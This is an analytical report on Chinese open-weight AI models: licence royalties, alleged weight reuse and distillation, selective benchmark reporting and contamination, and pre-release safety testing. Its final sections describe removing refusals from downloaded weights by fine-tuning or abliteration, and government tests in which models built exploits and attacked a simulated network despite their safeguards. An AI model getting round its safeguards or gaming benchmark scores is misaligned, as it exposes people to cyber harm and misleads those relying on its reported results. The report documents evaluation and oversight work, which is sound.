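*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba copied Moonshot's display rule, with the same limits of 100 million monthly users and $20 million in monthly revenue. But Alibaba also restricted "AI work assistants", which Moonshot did not. The licence for the medium-sized Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which a user posted on Qwen's Hugging Face page, defines these as independent products mainly for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. A start-up that builds a rival to Qoder on this model therefore needs Alibaba's permission. The clause mainly protects a complementary asset, Alibaba's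 own assistants, rather than recovering money from hosts.

Flash-Next has stricter terms than the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, since even a host with $1 million of revenue needs a licence. Alibaba has not explained why. One possible reason is that few small companies can afford to host a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, whereas many could host Flash-Next and take customers from Alibaba. Alibaba's small models, including Qwen3.8-27B and the Qwen4 model it published in December, still use Apache 2.0.

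MiniMax restricted commercial use the most, then partly relaxed its terms. Its licence for M2.7 prohibited all commercial use without written permission. Its later licence for M3 lets companies use the model commercially if they display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once by email. They need permission only if their products that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year. If a provider's whole platform counts as a product that uses M3, the provider in the example would need permission. The M3 licence also bans military use.

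Z.ai changed its terms too, but apparently not to make money. GLM-5.3's licence is almost identical to the MIT licence, except that companies hosting the model must pass a security review if their corporate group earns more than $10 billion a year, and Z.ai decides what the review involves (*GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze). This affects Alibaba and Tencent as well as Amazon and Microsoft. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash remains under the MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it more than four times as often as GLM-5.3, but it is also much easier to run, so the licence may have made no difference.

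DeepSeek still uses the MIT licence, so Amazon could sell V4 Pro or V4.1-Flash at any scale and owe DeepSeek nothing. DeepSeek released V3 under a tighter custom licence but switched to MIT with R1, and many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Rivalry thus made licences looser in 2025, but some of the same firms tightened theirs a year later.

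### How a royalty changes the decision to publish

A royalty raises the lowest price that a host can afford to charge. In the earlier illustration, a host's chips cost it $4.80 per million tokens, and competition pushed the price down to a little above that. If the host must hand over 30 percent of its revenue, the lowest price it can afford is

4.80 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ $6.86

A royalty also makes publishing less costly for the developer. Suppose the developer and the hosts all charge $15 per million tokens and have the same costs. The developer makes $10.20 on every million tokens it sells itself. When a customer leaves for another host, the developer still collects $4.50, or about 44 percent of the profit it would have made. In the rule for when publishing pays, the loss *sP* therefore shrinks to

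(1 − *k*) × *sP*

where *k* is the share of the lost profit that royalties replace, here 0.44.

Without a royalty, the hypothetical conglomerate with no open rival would gain $25 million and lose $40 million by publishing its model, so it keeps the model closed. With the royalty, the loss falls to about $22.4 million, so it publishes. But if the stricter licence deterred enough users to cost it $3 million in publicity and cloud profits, it would keep the model closed.

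The conglomerate would also keep the model closed if hosts undercut its price. If they charged $10, the royalty would be only $3 per million tokens, and the conglomerate's loss would rise to about $28 million. So a developer that depends on royalties wants its hosts to keep prices high, while customers hope open weights will lower them.

### Who signed, and did prices rise?

Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services firm, was the only company known to have announced a revenue-sharing agreement by August. It did not disclose the split. The Jerusalem Post's sources said some smaller cloud platforms had signed similar agreements, but did not name the platforms.

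The American host Together AI announced a partnership that will also cover Moonshot's future open-weight models, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article by Tencent's technology news service published by 华尔街见闻. Whether Together pays a share of its revenue is not public. Fireworks also hosts K3 and earns about fifty times the threshold above which Moonshot's licence requires an agreement, so it must have one if it is complying with the licence.

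Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still in early talks with Moonshot at the end of August. They had not settled how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot would see or how it could check the number of tokens sold. A bank might buy K3 as one item in a cloud contract worth tens of millions of dollars, with a discount on the whole package, and someone would have to decide how much of the revenue to attribute to K3. Moonshot would also need to verify sales without seeing the bank's data.

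A flat fee would avoid some of these problems. MiniMax sells commercial licences through the software company Comfy, either for a fixed monthly price or under a yearly volume contract. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* gives no public price list.

The K3 licence does not seem to have deterred many hosts. Seven providers offered the model through OpenRouter on the day its weights were released, according to Willison. A month later, 华尔街见闻 reported at least ten across the market, including DigitalOcean, Modal, Baseten and DeepInfra. Several of them run K3 on their own chips instead of reselling Moonshot's service. The three big clouds did not offer K3, which was more serious because large companies buy most of their computing from them and few can run a model of K3's size themselves.

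K3's prices hardly fell when other hosts began selling it. Most of the seven original providers charged the same as Moonshot. By late August DigitalOcean and a few others charged slightly less. The hosts have different costs, so one would expect their prices to differ more. 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that Moonshot had told them what to charge.

A 30 percent royalty would by itself explain a price of $15 per million output tokens only if the host's other costs were close to $10.50. The shortage of computing power may matter more, because a host that can sell all its capacity at $15 has no reason to charge $12. Comparing K3 with an equally popular MIT-licensed model, served on the same chips in the same month, would be a better test of the royalty's effect on price.

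Qwen3.8-Max's higher threshold leaves more small hosts free to compete on price, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that they would. But they cannot sell quite the same product. The official version offers image input, a non-thinking mode and a default context (the amount of text it can take in at once) of one million tokens. Qwen's model card lists a standard context of about 262,000 tokens for the downloadable version, which users can extend.

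### Lessons from MongoDB, Elastic and Redis

Database companies had the same problem before AI developers did. MongoDB gave away its database and sold a hosted version, but cloud companies could sell hosted versions too. In October 2018, MongoDB adopted a licence that requires anyone who offers the database as a service to publish the code for the whole service, including the software for backups and monitoring. No large cloud company wanted to do that, so in practice they had to negotiate with MongoDB or stop offering the database. The Open Source Initiative does not consider the licence open source.

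Amazon did neither, and in January 2019 it launched DocumentDB, its own database that works with programs written for MongoDB. Alibaba's cloud business did reach a deal with MongoDB that year, so Alibaba has itself paid under such an arrangement. MongoDB's revenue grew from under $300 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later, mainly from its own hosted service. The licence may have helped, but the company was already growing fast.

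Elastic, which makes search software, and Redis, which makes a fast database, had more trouble. When Elastic tightened its licence in 2021, Amazon built a competitor, OpenSearch, from the last permissively licensed version. Redis changed its terms in 2024, and within weeks Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing a free alternative called Valkey. Both firms later restored an open-source option, Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025.

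Amazon would find it much harder to do this to Moonshot. It could take the K2 weights, which have looser terms, but it would need an enormous amount of training to make them as good as K3. Outside programmers had also written parts of Elastic's and Redis's software and felt cheated when the terms changed, but few outsiders help train Kimi models.

In other ways Moonshot is weaker than MongoDB was. Moving a company's records to another database can take months, but a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Hosts can already get strong models from DeepSeek under the MIT licence, and from Tencent and StepFun under Apache 2.0. 华尔街见闻 therefore regards 30 percent as the most Moonshot can ask while K3 is ahead, and expects Moonshot's bargaining power to fall once a cheaper open model catches up.

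Moonshot's legal position is also less certain. Copyright protects the code that programmers write for a database, but courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights, which a training process produces. If it does not, a host that never signed an agreement might be able to ignore the licence. Most hosts would probably still prefer a deal, because they want technical help and early access to the next model.

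### Fair payment or the end of open source?

Supporters think it reasonable for companies that make money from K3 to help pay for it. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page argued that such a model takes many people and a lot of money to build, so it is natural to protect it from very large companies. The blog Interconnected also found Moonshot's wish for income understandable. A royalty lets Moonshot earn something from customers it lacks the capacity to serve.

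Licence fees could bring Moonshot substantial revenue but are unlikely to cover all its costs. If other hosts sold $1 billion of K3 a year, Moonshot would collect $300 million at the full 30 percent rate, roughly doubling the annual revenue it was reportedly making in June. But Fireworks' $1 billion in revenue comes from many models. If K3 accounted for a tenth of it, Moonshot would receive at most $30 million from Fireworks.

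Critics object that a model isn't open if a company needs permission to sell it. Another user in the same discussion said that K3 was "not even open weights", because no business with less than $20 million of revenue could afford to run it. That is an exaggeration, since the twelve chips K3 needs would cost about $315,000 a year at an illustrative rent of $3 an hour each, and companies of any size may use it internally without asking. The complaint is more accurate for companies that host the model for others. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that sells models exceeds it.

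K3 is still an open-weight model, though the need for permission is one more reason not to call it open source. Willison notes that Moonshot's own materials consistently call K3 "open weight".

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but Constantin reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's licence may not qualify.

The US government poses a more practical danger. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban merely downloading weights, because the law may treat them as information. The government could more easily prohibit a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected explains that if the United States put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host that owed it royalties would clearly be doing business with it. A host using DeepSeek's weights has no such contract. In July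 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist.

The news site Forkast is more critical of Alibaba, arguing that the company gives away weights to spread its technology and then intends to charge or control anyone who builds competing infrastructure on it. The rule on work assistants supports this reading, but a company with $40 million of revenue can still host Qwen3.8-Max and compete with Alibaba's cloud without paying Alibaba.

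The best evidence that strict terms can keep a model open comes from Ryan Lee, a MiniMax employee. After users attacked the M2.7 licence, he told them that colleagues had disagreed about whether to release the model at all. He said he had pushed for publication and that the licence was "the best outcome I could get". He was trying to calm angry customers, so he had a reason to present the licence as a compromise. But his account is more credible because he also admitted that MiniMax had been wrong to call it a modified MIT licence, and because employees rarely reveal such disputes.

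Lee said his other reason was that some hosts compressed MiniMax's models too heavily or set them up badly, and users blamed MiniMax for the results. Several users replied that MiniMax could use its trademark to solve this, letting anyone host the model but allowing only good hosts to use the name. That would deal with the bad hosts without restricting anyone else, but it would bring in no money.

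Moonshot's record proves less. It published K3.1 Pro after introducing the K3 licence, but it had also published K2 without asking hosts for anything.

Alibaba could have released Qwen4-Max in November on the same terms as Qwen3.8-Max, or on stricter ones, but chose not to. Even a host that pays 30 percent may be worth much less to Alibaba than a customer who uses the model on Alibaba's own computers. Moonshot, which is short of computing power, has more to gain from a royalty.

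## What shortcuts has the race encouraged in building models?

Z.ai and MiniMax spend more than twice their revenue on research, and the leading Chinese developers replace their flagships within months, so faster or cheaper ways to build a good model are very tempting. A developer can start from another company's weights, train on the answers of another company's model (distillation), or make a mediocre model look better by selectively reporting or inflating its test scores. It may also cut safety testing. The evidence for reused weights is strong in one case, a model that Huawei published in 2025, while the best-known distillation allegations rest on the accuser's private records. Competition among Chinese firms is a plausible motive for all of these shortcuts, but nobody has shown that it caused any of them.

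### Did Huawei build Pangu on Alibaba's Qwen?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only a few of its many small networks for each token. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. According to its technical report, the training text totaled 13 trillion tokens.

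Four days later, an analysis posted on GitHub under the name HonestAGI argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that Alibaba published in 2024, by copying parts of it into a larger model and training the result further. The accompanying paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors, but the names may be pseudonyms. In *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, zhangxinyue (2025) described a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

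Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could build on it if it kept the required notices. The serious part of the accusation is that Huawei hid the model's origin and claimed training it had not done.

The analysts also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code. This is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but weak evidence that it used Alibaba's weights, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model and still train its own weights from scratch.

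Huawei gave a similar explanation. On 5 July its Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had developed Pangu by further training another company's model. It said some basic components drew on other developers' open-source code and that it had marked the copyright as the licences required (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

### How the fingerprint works

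A model fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that helps show whether the model was derived from another. HonestAGI's version takes only a few lines of code to compute.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) that control how the model relates each token to the others. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they spread. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives a curve for each type of matrix.

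To compare models whose numbers differ in overall size, they rescaled each curve to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

(σ_layer − mean of the curve) / standard deviation of the curve

They then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, which is 1 if the curves have exactly the same shape and about 0 if their shapes are unrelated. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927.

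That number means little without a baseline. The heights of any two unrelated children, measured every year from age two to sixteen, would correlate at well over 0.9 because all children grow. Similarly, the weights of many language models might spread out more in the later layers. A high correlation suggests common descent only if correlations between unrelated models are usually lower.

Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models with one another. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. Pangu's score of 0.927 is far above that of the typical pair but only slightly above that of the closest Qwen relatives, and twelve models is a small sample. The method did detect several known cases of one model being derived from another. The most relevant was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

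After the original GitHub repository disappeared, sweetsky123 posted a copy, *LLM-Fingerprint*, with further tests. One examined biases, extra numbers that some models add to the query, key and value calculations. Alibaba used them in Qwen models up to version 2.5 and then dropped them, and most other open models don't have them. Pangu has them too, and their pattern across the layers is nearly identical to Qwen2.5-14B's. This is stronger evidence than another high correlation, because to get this result independently, Huawei would have had to choose an unusual design and then arrive at almost the same pattern.

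### Later tests of the fingerprint and of Pangu

The fingerprint has done well at recognising models that share a common ancestor. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that it classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a standard set of related and unrelated models. They had no reason to overstate its accuracy, because they were promoting a rival method, which scored 100 percent.

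*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) was more critical of the fingerprint. It found that the fingerprint often could not distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series, such as a small and a large Qwen. But the fingerprint gave high scores to models that developers had built from the same base, which is the relationship alleged between Pangu and Qwen. The criticism therefore weakens the case against Huawei less than it first appears to.

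A more worrying possibility for HonestAGI is that fingerprints partly reflect a model's training text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training a model on children's stories or on computer code. Existing fingerprint methods responded largely to how similar the texts were and did not reliably show whether one model descended from another. Huawei and Alibaba presumably trained on much of the same Chinese and English web text, but so did other Chinese developers, and their models match Qwen2.5-14B much less closely.

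Two academic groups have since tested Pangu with different methods. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined products of the attention matrices and found that Pangu was closest to Qwen2.5-14B and to a model Nvidia had built from it. They called this a potential connection and said that "further evidence is needed". In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how the shape of the weight matrices' eigenvalue distributions changes from layer to layer. A matrix's eigenvalue distribution describes, roughly, how strongly it stretches data in various directions.

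| Model compared with Pangu Pro MoE | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.91 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which Nvidia built on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.30 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 |

Pangu's score of 0.91 proves little by itself, because in another test by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.92 against the original Llama-7B, and they count those two models as unrelated. The 0.30 for Qwen1.5-14B is more informative, since one might expect Pangu to resemble that older Qwen model as well if Huawei had merely copied Alibaba's general approach. However, the researchers took Pangu's descent from Qwen as given and used it to show that their method worked, rather than setting out to settle the dispute.

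Shared weights are the most likely explanation of all these results. But the tests all examine the same published files, and none of the researchers had access to Huawei's training records. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that no neutral party could recompute HonestAGI's numbers during the dispute. Huawei could largely settle the matter by releasing copies of the model saved early in training. If the model was trained from scratch, its weights started as random numbers, so the first copies should look nothing like Qwen.

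### Rivalry outside Huawei and inside it

By 6 July a long anonymous letter titled *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu", was circulating in China. The writer claimed to work at Noah's Ark Lab in the "fourth column", which built the main language model, while a separate "sixteenth column" worked on small models. As proof, the writer named managers and described an office move in Suzhou and a Saturday tea at which the company served crayfish. According to the letter, staff spent weeks or months in Suzhou hotels, away from their families, to meet deadlines.

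The writer accused the small-model group of retraining competitors' models and presenting them as Huawei's own, while colleagues who trained models from scratch got less credit. According to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*, the letter said Huawei had used outside models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek. The details suggest the writer knew the laboratory well, but even an employee can be wrong about another team's work or resent it. HonestAGI said other people claiming to be on the team had confirmed the story, but admitted that it could not verify who they were.

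The letter is the only direct evidence that domestic rivalry led Huawei to take a shortcut, and it describes competition between Huawei's own teams as well as with DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* points out that Huawei was also under pressure to show that its chips could train strong models despite American export controls. Huawei would have wanted to show this even without Chinese competitors.

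Little more has become public since. Wang Yunhe, who led Noah's Ark Lab and the Pangu models, left Huawei in March 2026 and reportedly founded a start-up. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* mentioned the affair but did not report it as his reason for leaving.

Americans have also used Chinese models without crediting them. In 2024 a team including Stanford students presented Llama3-V, which turned out to be largely a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Part of the evidence was that Llama3-V could read oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing that the Chinese team had specially trained its own model to read. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Users noticed, and a co-founder conceded that the company should have said so.

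Counting such cases would still be unfair to open developers. Anyone could test Pangu because Huawei had published its weights. If OpenAI or ByteDance built a closed model on another developer's weights, outsiders could not run the same tests, and the company might never be held accountable.

### Anthropic's distillation allegations

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a normal technique. Developers use it to make small versions of their own large models, and DeepSeek explicitly allows others to distill R1. It becomes a shortcut that takes advantage of a rival when the rival's terms forbid it, as Anthropic's do for anyone building a competing model.

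In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

Sixteen million exchanges is not much text by the standards of AI training. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, an invented but reasonable figure, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Huawei claimed to have trained Pangu on about 800 times as much. Sixteen billion tokens is too little to build a whole flagship model, but it could matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when a developer uses a smaller number of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. DeepSeek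 used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1, so even 150,000 could be useful.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation from OpenAI about R1 in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That explanation is plausible for publicly available text, but it would not account for 150,000 private exchanges with Claude, if Anthropic is right about who was behind the accounts.

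Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check these records. They also cannot test the claim by fingerprinting the models' weights, because a model trained on another's answers inherits none of its weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out. Anthropic was not a neutral source, since it sells a competing product and used the allegations to argue for stricter chip controls. But it gave specific numbers for named companies, which would have been risky to invent.

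If the allegations are true, they are better evidence of a race to catch up with American developers than of rivalry within China. Anthropic said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax may have wanted to beat Moonshot, but it would have had the same reason to study the best available model without that rival. A shortage of computing power also makes distillation attractive, because buying worked examples can be cheaper than having a model discover good solutions by trial and error.

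American developers have trained on the output of one another's models too, though the public examples are mostly small or accidental. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 outputs from an OpenAI model. Later that year xAI's chatbot, Grok, refused a request, citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer said Grok had picked up ChatGPT text from the web, which is essentially the explanation DeepSeek gave for R1.

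### Why imitation may fail on long tasks

Distillation works best when the student can finish a task before it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made. Suppose the student has a 1 percent chance of departing from the teacher at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one departure in *n* steps is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If a model has an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error in a ten-step task is about 10 percent. For a 100-step task, such as a long programming job with many commands and corrections, the chance is about 63 percent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent per step would lower that to about 10 percent, but the chance for a 500-step task would still be 39 percent.

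Whether a student model can recover from its first mistake matters more than how likely that mistake is. A student trained only on the teacher's successful work may have no examples of recovering from its own mistakes. If it deletes the wrong file at step 20, it is in a situation the teacher's examples did not cover, and its next choices may be worse. With a 1 percent chance of error at each step and no ability to recover, a student would spend about 37 of 100 steps off course on average. If it corrected each mistake at the next step, it would spend only about one step off course.

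A departure is not necessarily a mistake, since there are usually several ways to fix a program. Developers can also let the student model attempt tasks itself and reward it when it succeeds, which gives it practice in recovering from its errors. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, in some of its requests, asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can guide a student's own attempts, so they don't have the same limit as copied answers.

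Taboga considers both the cost and the effectiveness of distillation unresolved. His figures for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched five months after Anthropic's accusation, suggest that Moonshot did more than imitate. K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's test of long business projects, which requires models to produce work such as spreadsheets and presentations. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on a separate test of practical work in many occupations. A model that only imitated Claude should do worst on these tasks. K3's scores don't rule out that Moonshot started with Claude's answers and then improved the model by other means.

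### Choosing the right test

Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max shows how a developer can give a flattering picture of a model using real results. The company said the model was near the top in coding. On DeepSWE, a coding test, it scored 75.7, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, according to Stan. But on Terminal-Bench, it trailed Opus 5.5 by 11 points and Kimi K3.1 by almost 19. Alibaba included both results in its own charts but built its announcement around the better one.

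Alibaba also said that Qwen4-Max had cut the average cost of a task on Work360, the company's internal test, from $4.43 to $1.67. The saving may be real, but customers can't tell whether the tasks resemble their own work.

The more tests there are, the easier it is to find one to lead. Imagine six equally good models and ten independent tests, with each model equally likely to come first on any of them. The chance that a given model leads at least one test is

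1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 84 percent

Nearly every developer could truthfully announce that its model was the best at something. As more rivals enter, each developer finds it harder to lead and has more reason to look for a test that suits its model. Artificial Analysis's test of whole software projects is a better guide because none of the three companies whose models it compared chose it. It put Qwen4-Max, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 within three points of one another.

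### Did the models see the questions in advance?

A developer's model can also score high because its training data included the test questions. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident, since popular test questions and their answers are all over the web. Deliberately training on the answers would be cheating, but the score alone doesn't show whether contamination was deliberate.

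Researchers can look for contamination by checking whether a model predicts the original questions suspiciously well. In the 2024 paper *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues did this for 31 models, most of them Chinese but also versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Grok. They found substantial signs that developers had trained on material from mathematics tests. Companies have long since replaced all of these models.

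The clearest case at a leading Chinese developer is Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was almost certainly trained on many of the questions in MATH-500, a widely used test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the model the first 60 percent of each question, and it reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time. It could not do this for any question on a newer test, published after the model, and a comparable Llama model rarely managed it on either test. These results do not show that Alibaba put the questions in the training data to raise the model's score.

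Such a test would be harder to run on Qwen4-Max. Xu and colleagues' method requires the probability a model assigns to each successive token, which anyone can calculate from published weights but hosted services often do not reveal. Withholding a flagship model's weights therefore makes the company's test scores harder to check. The safest alternative is to use questions that were written after the model finished training or have been kept secret.

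The accusations against Huawei included training on test questions, but HonestAGI did not investigate this, and the claim remains an anonymous allegation.

The best-known American example of a misleading score is from Meta. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned the ranking with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model people could download. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

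Meta was competing with DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, so its conduct fits the idea that rivalry encourages flattering scores, but it does not suggest that rivalry among Chinese firms is especially harmful. A better test would compare companies' announced scores with independent results for the same models, and see whether the gap widens when several rivals launch within a few weeks of one another.

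## Has competition weakened safety testing before release?

A developer can also save time by testing a model less for dangers. Z.ai reported no results on cyberattacks or on refusing harmful requests when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, and it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Other Chinese developers have also published little about safety. But nobody has shown that competition led them to test less, and some American companies under similar pressure have done no better.

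### Why testing matters more for open weights

The developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake after launch. If customers use the model to write malicious software, the developer can close their accounts, block certain requests or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and usually cannot see what people do with them.

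Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters alongside the models they host. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and remove the refusals. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. Another is abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights so that the model no longer produces it.

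Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that fine-tuning that looks harmless can have this effect without standard tests detecting it. A hospital that trains Kimi K3 further on its own patient files could end up with a less cautious model and not know it.

A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that published weights are safe. Before releasing them, a developer needs to know what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals.

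Openness makes independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without asking Z.ai for access. But by then anyone could download it, including people who wanted to misuse it.

### What have Chinese developers promised and published?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous flaws), set up internal structures for managing risk, and be more transparent about what their models can do. The commitments are voluntary and don't specify a test result that would require a company to hold a model back. A company can keep its red-teaming promise by testing in private, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

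Zhipu had made a more specific promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Along with American and European companies, it agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025, but it missed the deadline.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's results on programming but, according to CAISI, none on cyberattacks, refusals or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. Z.ai's programming results placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

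Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 compares its scores with those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. NVIDIA's own card for K3 lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "undisclosed". Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, notes that K3 arrived with a government assessment of its capabilities but no audit of its honesty or its willingness to cause harm.

The preview of Qwen3.8 on 19 July, three days after K3's launch, looks the most hurried. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it came with no model card or test scores. In May, by contrast, Alibaba had published a full set of results for Qwen3.7-Max. However, this was only a preview, and Alibaba had more than three weeks to run tests before it released the weights, whether or not it did so.

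The US government's CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its evaluation on 1 May. Customers could not read DeepSeek's own rules for handling dangerous abilities until seven months later.

### What did government testers find?

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 can both help with cyberattacks, but they are less capable than the best closed American models. The strongest evidence comes from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

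| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% |

K3's score comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. That study gives GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score, 24 percent, without changing the order. The testers turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. This makes the comparison fair, because someone who downloads K3 can run it without filters too.

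K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The same testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so at step 17 K3 had done less than half the work.

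K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10 percent and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

An attacker with a private copy of the model can keep trying for as long as they have computing power, whereas a company hosting the model might notice and close the account. But ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it initial access.

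The models' safeguards did little to stop this. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks that CAISI gave it, even when the testers used known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

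GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. CAISI's 2025 evaluation had listed security as a shortcoming of earlier DeepSeek models, so at least one Chinese developer now does better on security. CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2 are especially credible because it is part of a government that is trying to stay ahead of China in AI.

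### Are Chinese models less safe than American ones?

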